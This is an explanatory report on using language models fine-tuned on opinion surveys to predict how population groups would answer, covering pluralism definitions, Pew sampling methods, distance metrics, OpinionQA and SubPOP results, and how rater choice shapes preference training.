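# Using survey-trained opinion models to stand in for a population when aligning AI assistants

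## Opinion surveys, language models and three meanings of pluralism

A survey-trained opinion model is a language model fine-tuned on opinion survey results to predict how members of a named group would divide over the answers to a question. Some researchers have proposed using such models as stand-ins for the public in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Developers of AI assistants already collect human judgments to train and test their products, but often from paid raters who may differ greatly from the public. A stand-in would instead predict how a representative sample would have answered.

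In January 2026 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 8,512 US adults whether marijuana should be legal. Cerda and Gramlich (2026), in *10 facts about Americans and marijuana*, report that 55% wanted it legal for medical and recreational use, 33% for medical use only, and 11% not at all; the remaining 1% gave no answer. The groups within that public differ a good deal:

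| Group | Medical and recreational (%) | Medical only (%) | Not legal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US adults | 55 | 33 | 11 |
| Democrats and leaners | 67 | 27 | 6 |
| Republicans and leaners | 44 | 39 | 16 |
| Conservative Republicans | 38 | 43 | 19 |
| Moderate and liberal Republicans | 54 | 33 | 13 |
| Adults aged 75 and over | 34 | 51 | 13 |

Suppose someone asks an assistant the same question. Evidence about health and crime is relevant but doesn't settle it. If the assistant declines to answer or picks a side, it leaves out the disagreement. How should it handle that disagreement?

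### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, that is, can represent people's differing values and perspectives. In the paper's notation, a model M receives a query x and returns a response y.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to x. An answer counts as reasonable when the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or when "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A developer may also exclude answers on other grounds, such as safety. A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that its output covers every answer in the window and none outside it. Such an assistant would set out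 all three positions on marijuana if the 11% of adults who hold the third count as a significant swath, but the definition sets no threshold. Each answer in the window appears once, whether it is held by a majority or by 11% of adults. Sorensen and colleagues note that this risks false balance, and suggest that the model might state how much support each answer has.

A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set A of attributes, which may be groups, schools of thought or particular values, if it can be asked to reflect any attribute a in A and its response M(x, a) does so faithfully. For example, a user might ask the assistant how a Republican would answer the marijuana question. In the table, Republicans and Democrats have the same most common answer, legalisation for both uses, so an assistant that gave only that answer would erase the difference between the parties. It would also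 misrepresent conservative Republicans, who lean towards medical use only. To be faithful, the response has to convey how Republicans divide, unless the user asks about a narrower group.

For distributional pluralism one first names a reference population G. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give any response as G is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

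P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where the left side is the model's probability of answering y, the right side is the share of people who do, and g is the group or population in question. Over a hundred separate conversations the assistant would endorse full legalisation about 55 times, medical use about 33 times and prohibition about 11 times. Each user would meet one opinion, and a harmful opinion would come up as often as people hold it. With g set to Republicans the target becomes 44, 39 and 16, and the steerable and distributional aims then coincide.

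A stand-in must be distributionally pluralistic to be useful, because its purpose is to predict how people divide, but that doesn't mean the assistant should be. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism chiefly for simulating or studying a population, and they doubt its value where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. A developer could, without contradiction, use a distributional stand-in to find out which answers have enough support to enter an Overton window, and then build an assistant that presents them all.

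### From a survey to an answer distribution

Both the stand-in and any test of it depend on knowing how people's opinions actually divide. The 55% in Pew's marijuana result is an estimate for all US adults based on a few thousand of them, and Pew can generalise from that group because of how it chose and counted them. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the organisation draws households at random from a US Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, then invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. The result is a probability sample, meaning that people are selected by chance with odds the pollster knows. An online poll open to anyone is not a probability sample, however many people take it.

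Survey weights then correct the mismatches that remain. Each panel member starts with a weight based on their chance of being recruited, so that people from groups with a low chance count for more. Pew adjusts these weights until the sample matches outside benchmarks on traits such as age, education, race, religion, party and vote in 2024. In the January survey, Pew included extra Asian adults and adults under 30 to measure their opinions more precisely, and the weights return both groups to their true share of the population. Democrats and people who lean Democratic made up 51% of respondents before weighting and 48% after. The answer distribution for a question is the weighted share of respondents who chose each option.

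The margin of sampling error was 1.4 percentage points for the whole sample but 6.0 for the 544 Asian adults, so the "truth" about a small group is itself fairly imprecise. Nonresponse is a less visible weakness. Of the panel members Pew approached for this survey, 92% answered, but the response rate is only 3% when it includes everyone who ignored the first letter, declined to join or later dropped out. Weights correct imbalances in the traits Pew measures, but one still has to assume that people who answer surveys think much like otherwise similar people who do not.

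Pew's respondents choose from a fixed list of options, which limits the positions they can express but makes their answers easy to count and lets a researcher put the identical question to a language model. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models a survey question with lettered options, ended the prompt with the word "Answer:", and recorded the log probability of each letter. Their example asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Prompted to answer as a Democrat, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 assigned log probabilities of −0.6 to "a great deal", −0.8 to "a fair amount", and less than −13 to the two remaining answers. Exponentiating these numbers and rescaling them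 to sum to one gives an answer distribution in the same form as Pew's, with about 55% on "a great deal", 45% on "a fair amount", and almost nothing on the other two.

The procedure requires access to the probabilities, which are often miscalibrated, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). A researcher can instead have the model answer many times in the role of a group member, a form of persona prompting, or ask it for percentages. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared these two methods on 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. Asking for percentages came closer to the human distribution in 77% of cases. The repeated persona answers varied far too little, with a standard deviation that was on average 0.423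 below the human one, while that of the stated percentages was on average 0.042 above it. A claim about "the model's opinions" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher elicited them.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Suppose that people divide 50/30/20 over three ordered answers and a model divides 70/20/10. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

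TV = ½ (|0.5 − 0.7| + |0.3 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.1|) = 0.20.

The model assigns a fifth of its probability to the wrong answers. For comparison, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports distances of about 0.06 between recent survey results and the predictions of a purpose-built population model, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were about as close.

Total variation ignores how far apart the answers are. Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. With the three answers placed at 0, 0.5 and 1, the model has 0.2 too much probability at 0. Moving 0.1 to the middle takes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 units of work and moving 0.1 to the far end takes 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so the distance is 0.15.

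Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for this reason. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is much closer than one that always answers "not at all", but total variation is 1 for both. With the four answers evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distances are one third and 1. Their alignment score is one minus this distance, averaged over questions, so the 50/30/20 example would score 0.85.

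A model's predictions can be a small distance from a group's answers and still omit one of them. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70/20/10 and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model has dropped an answer that one person in ten holds. On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance would be even smaller, at 0.05, because the model has shifted those responses by only one step.

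### What OpinionQA found, and why preference training matters

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys with the answer distributions of the US public and of 60 groups within it. They tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Each group's answers were closer to the general public's than any model's were. Most models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group modestly improved its match with that group, but the disparities in how well models matched different groups remained.

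Developers had used human feedback to bring models closer to what people want, but the newer models trained this way tended to match the public's opinions worse than models without this training. OpenAI's versions had shifted towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was 99%, which is more unanimous than any group of actual Democrats. All nine models were poor matches for the opinions of people aged 65 and over, and OpenAI's description of its raters listed almost nobody of that age.

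Those models are long out of date, but the lean remains. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports a rerun on OpenAI's later GPT-4.1, in which the model's alignment scores were 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. The gap of 0.047 is modest and easily changed. Fine-tuning on right-coded economic material cut it to 0.008, while left-coded material about music raised it to 0.076.

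Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, and its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Prompting the model to answer as someone from a particular country could exaggerate how common a view was there. When asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, though only about 31% of Russians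 give that answer.

Part of the explanation is preference training, which adjusts a model to favour responses that raters marked as better. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses and the developer fits a reward model that gives each response a single score. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from the starting model. Both stages can lose information about disagreement among raters.

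Pluralism is first lost in the scoring. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree for reasons not recorded in the reward model's data, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they win against the others on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins seven pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so training favours red, although three of the five people like blue best. That compromise may be sensible for a colour, but it is less so in the case that Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine, a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users give low ratings to information about grants for poor students. Because the score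 averages over all users, the assistant stops giving this information to the few who need it.

The second stage amplifies whatever majority the scores contain. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the optimum for two responses when a share p of raters prefers the first. The assistant's probability of giving that response is proportional to the starting model's probability times p^(1/β). If the starting model favors neither response, the odds between them are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, and developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, an 80/20 split, or odds of four to one, becomes about a million to one, and a 60/40 split becomes roughly 98/2. Real training may not reach these theoretical optima. Slocum and colleagues also accept that some amplification helps when raters differ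 through carelessness. In one widely used dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time and much of that disagreement may be noise, but the disagreement on the marijuana question plainly is not.

Measurements by Sorensen and colleagues support this. They compared models before and after such training using Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of the gap between distributions. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from US opinion on GlobalOpinionQA rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance from Japanese opinion rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The distances changed only slightly for GPT-3.

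Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a probe and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately. Advocates of stand-ins go further and propose three uses for predicted opinion. As a training signal, it would shape the assistant directly. Sorensen and colleagues raised the possibility of training on survey data but doubted how well the result would generalise to new questions, and datasets such as SubPOP now exist for fitting models to the answers of subpopulations. As a yardstick, a stand-in would give developers a distribution to compare an assistant's answers with, including on questions that no pollster has asked. As a voter, it would take a citizen's place in choosing among responses or among the rules an assistant follows. The closest design in Sorensen and colleagues is a jury in which a separate reward model approximates each member's judgment and a formula combines the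 results. They would still have human annotators check the outcome.

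## How a survey-trained opinion model is built and how closely it matches people

Published polls report a question, a group, and the share of the group that chose each answer, which is nearly the form of data that a survey-trained opinion model needs. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compiled about 70,000 of these results into a dataset called SubPOP and fine-tuned four openly available language models on it. They were thinking of pollsters, who might want to predict answers while designing a survey, but a developer of stand-ins for a population would need much the same method.

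### From poll results to a trained model

The training set contains 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 groups. Suh and colleagues defined the groups by traits such as region, education and ideology, and gave each group the same number of training examples, regardless of how many Americans belong to it. They excluded all the Pew surveys used in OpinionQA so that they could use about 500 OpinionQA questions to test the model on unfamiliar topics. Another 133 test questions come from the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC runs with its own respondents and methods.

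Each training example is a prompt that contains the name of a group and a question. One example pairs people living in the South with a question about the chances that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The options run from A, "very likely", to D, "very unlikely", with E for people who refused to answer. As in the OpinionQA procedure, the model's probabilities for the letters make up its answer distribution. Training then adjusts the model to bring this distribution closer to the one Pew found among Southerners. Suh and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. They started from models without instruction or preference training because earlier work had found that such models predict opinion better, which fits with the tendency of preference training to make minority answers less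 likely.

The quantity that training reduces is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the group's answers and the model's:

D_KL(p_H ‖ p_θ) = Σ p_H(a) ln [p_H(a) / p_θ(a)].

The sum runs over the answers a; p_H(a) is the share of the group that chose a, and p_θ(a) is the probability that the model gives it. For the people who divide 50/30/20 and the model that predicts 70/20/10, this comes to

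0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.092 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A perfect prediction would score zero.

The loss weights each logarithm by the share of people who gave that answer, so it is heaviest when the model puts a low probability on something many people said. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a group splits 70/20/10 and a model predicts 70/30/0. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.05, but the forward KL divergence is infinite. If the model puts 0.1% on the third answer, the loss is still about 0.38 nats, four times the loss in the first example, where the Wasserstein distance was three times as large. The reverse divergence uses the model's own probabilities as weights, so an answer with no probability adds nothing to the sum, and the total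 for 70/30/0 is only 0.12 nats.

The forward loss ignores the order of the answers. Swapping the labels "somewhat likely" and "very unlikely" in both distributions leaves the loss unchanged, although a model that mistakes one for the other has made a large error. Suh and colleagues judged the finished models by Wasserstein distance, which takes the order into account. They also decided against a simpler earlier method that trains only on each group's most common answer. On the marijuana question, that method would have given Republicans and Democrats the same target.

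### Results against a ceiling and a floor

A Wasserstein distance is hard to interpret without a bad score and a good score to compare it with, so Suh and colleagues calculated both. The bad score came from a guess that gives every option the same probability. To estimate the best score a predictor could be expected to get, they drew new samples from the real respondents and compared them with the original group. The distance between the two groups comes only from sampling noise.

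| Average Wasserstein distance from real groups | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted only | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted only | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The other two models, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, had errors between these on OpinionQA, at 0.102 and 0.096. Suh and colleagues report errors on OpinionQA 32% to 46% lower than the best alternative's, though the averages in their results table give 32% to 40%. Either way the gain is large, and it carried over to a survey that another institution designed and ran. The best fine-tuned model was still three times as far from real groups as a fresh sample of people would be. With four answers evenly spaced from 0 to 1, shifting 28%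 of a group by one step produces an error of 0.094.

Prompting also gave inconsistent results. Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 when the prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier question. It scored 0.209, worse than a uniform guess, when the prompt told it to answer "as if" it belonged to the group. Adding five worked examples from similar questions didn't help much. Modular Pluralism, a system that combines several models trained on different communities, scored 0.285.

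More data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the whole dataset. Suh and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B down to 0.07, which is still more than twice the floor. That would take about 80,000 questions if the number of groups stayed the same.

The gains were fairly even across groups. For each of the 22 groups, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between prompting and the human floor. The error fell from 0.196 to 0.105 for Republicans and from 0.172 to 0.099 for Democrats, which narrowed the difference between the two. Fine-tuning also reduced error for groups that the training data left out. SubPOP has no age groups, but the error for people aged 65 and over fell from 0.195 to 0.115, which is still the largest of any age group. All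 nine models in the original OpinionQA study matched this group poorly. Suh and colleagues suspect that the gains are even because every group gets equal space in the training data.

A model can lower its average error without using the group label, by predicting Americans' answers better overall while giving the same forecast for each group. To check for this, Suh and colleagues prompted the model for one group and compared its prediction with the real answers of another. If the model uses the label, its prediction for college graduates should fit college graduates best and fit steadily worse at each lower level of education, down to people who never finished high school. Real groups' answers also differ more the further apart the groups are in education. Llama-2-7B's predictions didn't show this pattern with prompting alone, but they did after fine-tuning, even though the training data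 covered only two of the six education levels.

Suh and colleagues offer the model as a tool for pilot testing, finding groups to oversample and trying out an analysis in advance, "not as a replacement for human participants". They also list what they had not examined, including people at the intersection of several identities, and the conditions under which generalisation might fail. Using the model to stand in for people in alignment goes beyond the uses they propose, because its predictions replace judgments that nobody then collects.

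### Does the model improve on the data it learned from?

A pollster could simply report a few hundred people's answers, so fine-tuning a model on them is worthwhile only if the model matches the whole population more closely than the sample does. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested this on 20 questions from each of five large European, Chinese and international surveys. They trained on small random samples and used each survey's full dataset to represent the whole population.

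SubPOP-style fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.119, slightly better than the raw sample's 0.135. With Llama3-8B the distance was 0.139, slightly worse than the sample. Prompting alone did far worse, at 0.942 for Qwen3-32B and 0.951 for Llama3-8B. These distances are on a different scale from SubPOP's.

Huang and colleagues' own method, Distribution Shift Alignment, assumes that a model may predict the differences between groups well even when it predicts each group's answers badly. It may be unable to predict how many people like sports cars but still predict that the young like them more than the middle-aged do. Training begins much as in SubPOP. A second stage uses pairs of imaginary respondents who are alike in every recorded trait but one, such as a rural and an urban resident of the same age and sex. The method estimates from all the pairs with that contrast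 how far answers shift at each point of the ranking from lowest score to highest. Applying the shift to the urban prediction gives a target for the rural one, and training adjusts only the prediction for the smaller subgroup. An estimate of rural opinion from a dozen rural respondents is noisy, but the estimated rural–urban difference is much steadier because it is pooled over many comparisons.

This lowered the distance to 0.103 for Qwen3-32B and 0.113 for Llama3-8B. Across their experiments, Huang and colleagues needed 53% to 69% less real data to reach a given accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they trained on part of the World Values Survey and tested on new questions, new populations or both. With Qwen3-32B, the distance was then 0.061, compared with 0.067 for SubPOP-style training.

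The method gets its accuracy by assuming that a change in one trait has the same effect whatever a person's other traits are. If going to college moved Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions on some question, the pooled shift would be wrong for both. Huang and colleagues also write the first-stage loss as the reverse KL divergence, which lacks the heavy penalty that SubPOP's loss imposes when a model gives almost no probability to an answer people chose. This may not matter much to a pollster who wants a better average, but it matters more to anyone who wants a stand-in to reflect the views of small minorities.

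### Models that are only prompted

Most negative findings about synthetic respondents concern models not trained on surveys. In September 2026, Pew published an experiment on whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. Its respondents were "digital twins", which an ordinary language model produces from a prompt containing a person's profile. Smith and five Pew colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to Smith (2026) in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, part of the same report.

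In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (December 2026) tested persona prompting on three leading models by comparing their answers with those that groups in the United States and Canada had given to ten high-quality surveys. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Ratto reported that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's overall average answer. The errors were larger for racial and ethnic minorities and for people who had less education, had lower incomes or were not working.

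A tailored answer can be less accurate than a generic one. A pollster who knew only that 55% of US adults want marijuana legal for all uses, and assumed the same of Republicans, would be off by 11 points, because the true Republican figure is 44%. A persona prompt that yielded 30% would correctly place Republicans below the national figure but would be off by 14 points. When groups differ only moderately, adjusting for the difference improves accuracy only if the model estimates its size quite well.

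Studies disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate differences between groups, so a single correction factor will not fix the errors. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which put the recorded attributes of real survey panelists in the prompt, found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitude, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. Ratto's results may partly explain the disagreement, since the models compressed group differences on some topics and inflated them on others, and different models could distort the same group in different ways on the same question. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one field at a time in a profile and found that the models' answers shifted with every demographic field, whether or not real people's answers vary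 with it.

For survey-trained models, SubPOP gives direct evidence that fine-tuning lowers the error on individual questions, makes predictions follow the group label and nearly removes the gap in accuracy between Republicans and Democrats. Its loss also discourages false unanimity, because a model that predicts near-universal agreement is penalized heavily for each dissenting answer. But SubPOP doesn't include Ratto's baseline of giving every group the survey average, which would be hard to beat. On the marijuana question, Republicans and Democrats are each at a Wasserstein distance of about 0.08 from all adults, while the best SubPOP model was off by 0.094 on an average question. A good part of what fine-tuning adds may be knowledge of the public as a whole. However, this comparison uses only one question for the baseline, and the survey average is available only to someone who has already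 run the survey.

The SubPOP tests did not check for some faults found in prompted models. Suh and colleagues described each group by one trait, so their results don't show whether a fine-tuned model would react to irrelevant details in a longer profile, or reverse a real difference between religious groups on a particular topic. The advantage that SubPOP found over Llama-3-70B may also be smaller against current systems, because Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 came about as close to survey results as a purpose-built population model did in the European study mentioned earlier. Ratto's findings from December 2026 suggest that some advantage remains for demographic groups, but a direct comparison would need both kinds of model to answer the same questions for the same groups.

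### Matching each question is not enough

All the results so far are for individual questions. Suppose that 60% of a population supports each of two rules for an assistant, and a stand-in predicts both figures perfectly. The share that supports both rules could still be anywhere from 20%, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if the same people support each rule. A stand-in that treats the answers as unrelated would predict 36%. The shares of people who give each answer to a single question form a marginal distribution, and the shares who give each combination of answers form the joint distribution. Many joint distributions can have the same marginals.

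Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared the two kinds of accuracy using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They tested Microsoft's small model Phi-3 with persona prompts and OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with separate fine-tuned modules for different groups, drawing 500 answers per question from each. OpinionGPT was trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of a group answer questions, such as one for asking Germans. It was not trained on survey results, so it is a different kind of model from SubPOP's.

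OpinionGPT matched the marginal distributions better than persona prompting for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompting made each group's answers too uniform, often reducing them to one stereotyped answer, while OpinionGPT often overstated disagreement within a group.

For the second comparison, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to every question with an ordered scale, then checked which questions' averages rise and fall together across the ten groups. For instance, if groups that attach more importance to family also show more respect for authority, those two questions are positively correlated. Finally, they measured how well the correlations in each model's answers matched those in the human data. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and two random halves of the human respondents reached 0.999. Both models scored very poorly, with persona prompting at 0.158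 and OpinionGPT, which had the better marginals, at 0.090. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, persona prompting rose to 0.240 and OpinionGPT fell to −0.018, which is no match at all.

Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separate modules may have drifted apart during training, while a prompted model uses the same parameters for every group. If so, SubPOP may have less of this problem, because it also uses one model for every group and changes only the label. Williams and colleagues cite SubPOP but did not test it. Phi-3 is also very small by current standards, so its scores are weak evidence of what a large model could do.

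The method of Williams and colleagues uses group averages, so it cannot show whether any single simulated person's answers are consistent with one another. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, shuffled real people's answers within each demographic group, so that each "person" had answers from several different people. They proved that this shuffling doesn't change the method's correlation score.

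Kumagae and Kaneko's alternative treats each respondent as a list of answers to 100 questions and asks how far each real person is from the nearest synthetic one. Their respondent coverage gap is

RCG = d₉₅(human → synthetic) / d₉₅(human → human).

The numerator is the distance from a real person to the nearest synthetic respondent, taken at the 95th percentile to reflect the people the simulation covers worst. The denominator is the distance to the nearest other real person, measured the same way. A ratio of 1 means the synthetic population covers people as well as another human sample would, and higher values are worse. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on US respondents to the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. Before each new question, the model received a set of demographic attributes and up to three of the synthetic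 respondent's earlier answers.

| Source of the synthetic respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Six prompted models, with marginals corrected | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Independent draws from the human marginals | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six prompted models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

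All six language models did worse than independent draws, which pick each answer at random from the real distribution for that question and ignore the person's other answers. The Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that also reproduces the correlation between each pair of questions, did much better than both the language models and the independent draws. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted these two baselines to the same respondents they tested them on, so the language models had less information, but anyone who proposes to replace respondents with a model has to accept that disadvantage.

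The models failed in two ways. Some, such as Llama-3.3-70B, produced mostly typical profiles and left out unusual people. Others, such as Qwen3.5-9B on the election survey, produced combinations of answers unlike any real respondent's. Generating more synthetic respondents improved the results slowly. With 10,000 for every 100 real respondents, the three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested at that scale still scored above 1. Stronger models did somewhat better. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did marginally better than independent draws but worse than the copula.

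The third row of the table is the most relevant to survey-trained models. For this row, Kumagae and Kaneko altered the models' answers until every question had the correct human distribution, which is what SubPOP's training would achieve if it worked perfectly. Coverage improved, and the models did better than the independent draws, but a substantial gap remained. They didn't test a survey-trained model, but they say their measure could be used to check whether fine-tuning that improves the marginals also makes the simulated people more realistic.

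There is reason to doubt that SubPOP, as it stands, can reproduce how one person's answers fit together. The model outputs a distribution for one question and one group at a time. If a developer draws a synthetic citizen's answers from those distributions one by one, the draws are independent of each other and also carry the model's prediction error. A developer could instead put the citizen's earlier answers into the prompt, and giving the prompted models their full answer history did lower the coverage gap in all twelve combinations of model and survey. But SubPOP's training data contain only group totals. Suh and colleagues consider this an advantage because totals are easier to obtain than individual responses. However, totals don't show which answers came from the same person, so a model would have to learn how to produce whole citizens from individual survey records or from its original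 training text.

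## Whose opinions are counted and how groups are combined

A developer with an accurate survey-trained model still has to decide whose opinions to predict and how to combine the predictions for different groups. Developers who use human raters must make the same decisions, though many do so by default when they hire whoever is available.

### Paid raters and national samples

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to recruit varied raters. They hired 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. The participants came from 75 countries but still skewed White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. For the United States and the United Kingdom, Kirk and colleagues obtained samples of 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but even these were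 somewhat skewed compared with recent census figures.

Pew's marijuana survey did not accept volunteers, and its weights cover several more traits than these three. Even if it were random, a sample of 300 would have a margin of sampling error of about 5.7 percentage points, compared with Pew's 1.4. Few public preference datasets record raters' demographics in as much detail as PRISM, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026). With most datasets, an outsider can't tell whose judgments a model learned from or correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented.

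The best argument for using surveys is that probability samples are chosen to represent a population and rater pools are not. An assistant has to handle contested questions somehow, and if its behaviour comes from a rater pool, that behaviour depends on who happened to want paid online work that month. With a probability sample, the pollster can estimate the error and critics can inspect the weights. A stand-in trained on such samples could extend their coverage to questions no pollster has asked, at little extra cost.

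The choice of raters can change which assistant is selected. Kirk and colleagues tested this by drawing groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, letting each group pick its favourite of the 21 models, and measuring how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups made up only of men also chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. However, 100 white participants chose better for the average American than 100 representative ones did, but left non-white participants worse off, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel.

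Kirk and colleagues also value participation for its own sake, as a matter of justice. An opinion model can't provide that, however well it predicts people's views, because using it replaces asking them.

### What changes when the raters change

Choosing among finished models is a mild test, since the raters don't help make them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on the ratings of different groups. Their 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, also came through Prolific. Each rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, conservatives rated responses about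 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they are most likely differences in odds, not in points on the rating scale.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

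| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Ali and colleagues describe these effects as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. In all three comparisons, the stricter raters produced the model with the better score. Women rated responses as more toxic, and their model was less toxic. Liberals and White participants rated responses as less emotionally aware, and their models showed more emotional awareness. A better score doesn't mean a model is better for everyone, because GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to one group's than to another's. Human experts did agree with its scores 85% of the time.

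How raters' disagreements were handled had a larger effect than which raters were chosen. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model, while training on the majority's rating lowered it by 0.158. That gap is more than twice the difference between using women's and men's ratings. Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, so majority voting seems to do worse because it ignores the minority's ratings. Training only on responses on which all raters agreed lowered toxicity least, by 0.039, but this rule also discards most of the data.

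People in the same group often disagreed too. Agreement on toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even if a rater pool matches the population on a few traits, its ratings therefore depend heavily on which individuals are chosen from each group. Ali and colleagues' sample also had too few conservatives and older adults, who are underrepresented in many rater pools.

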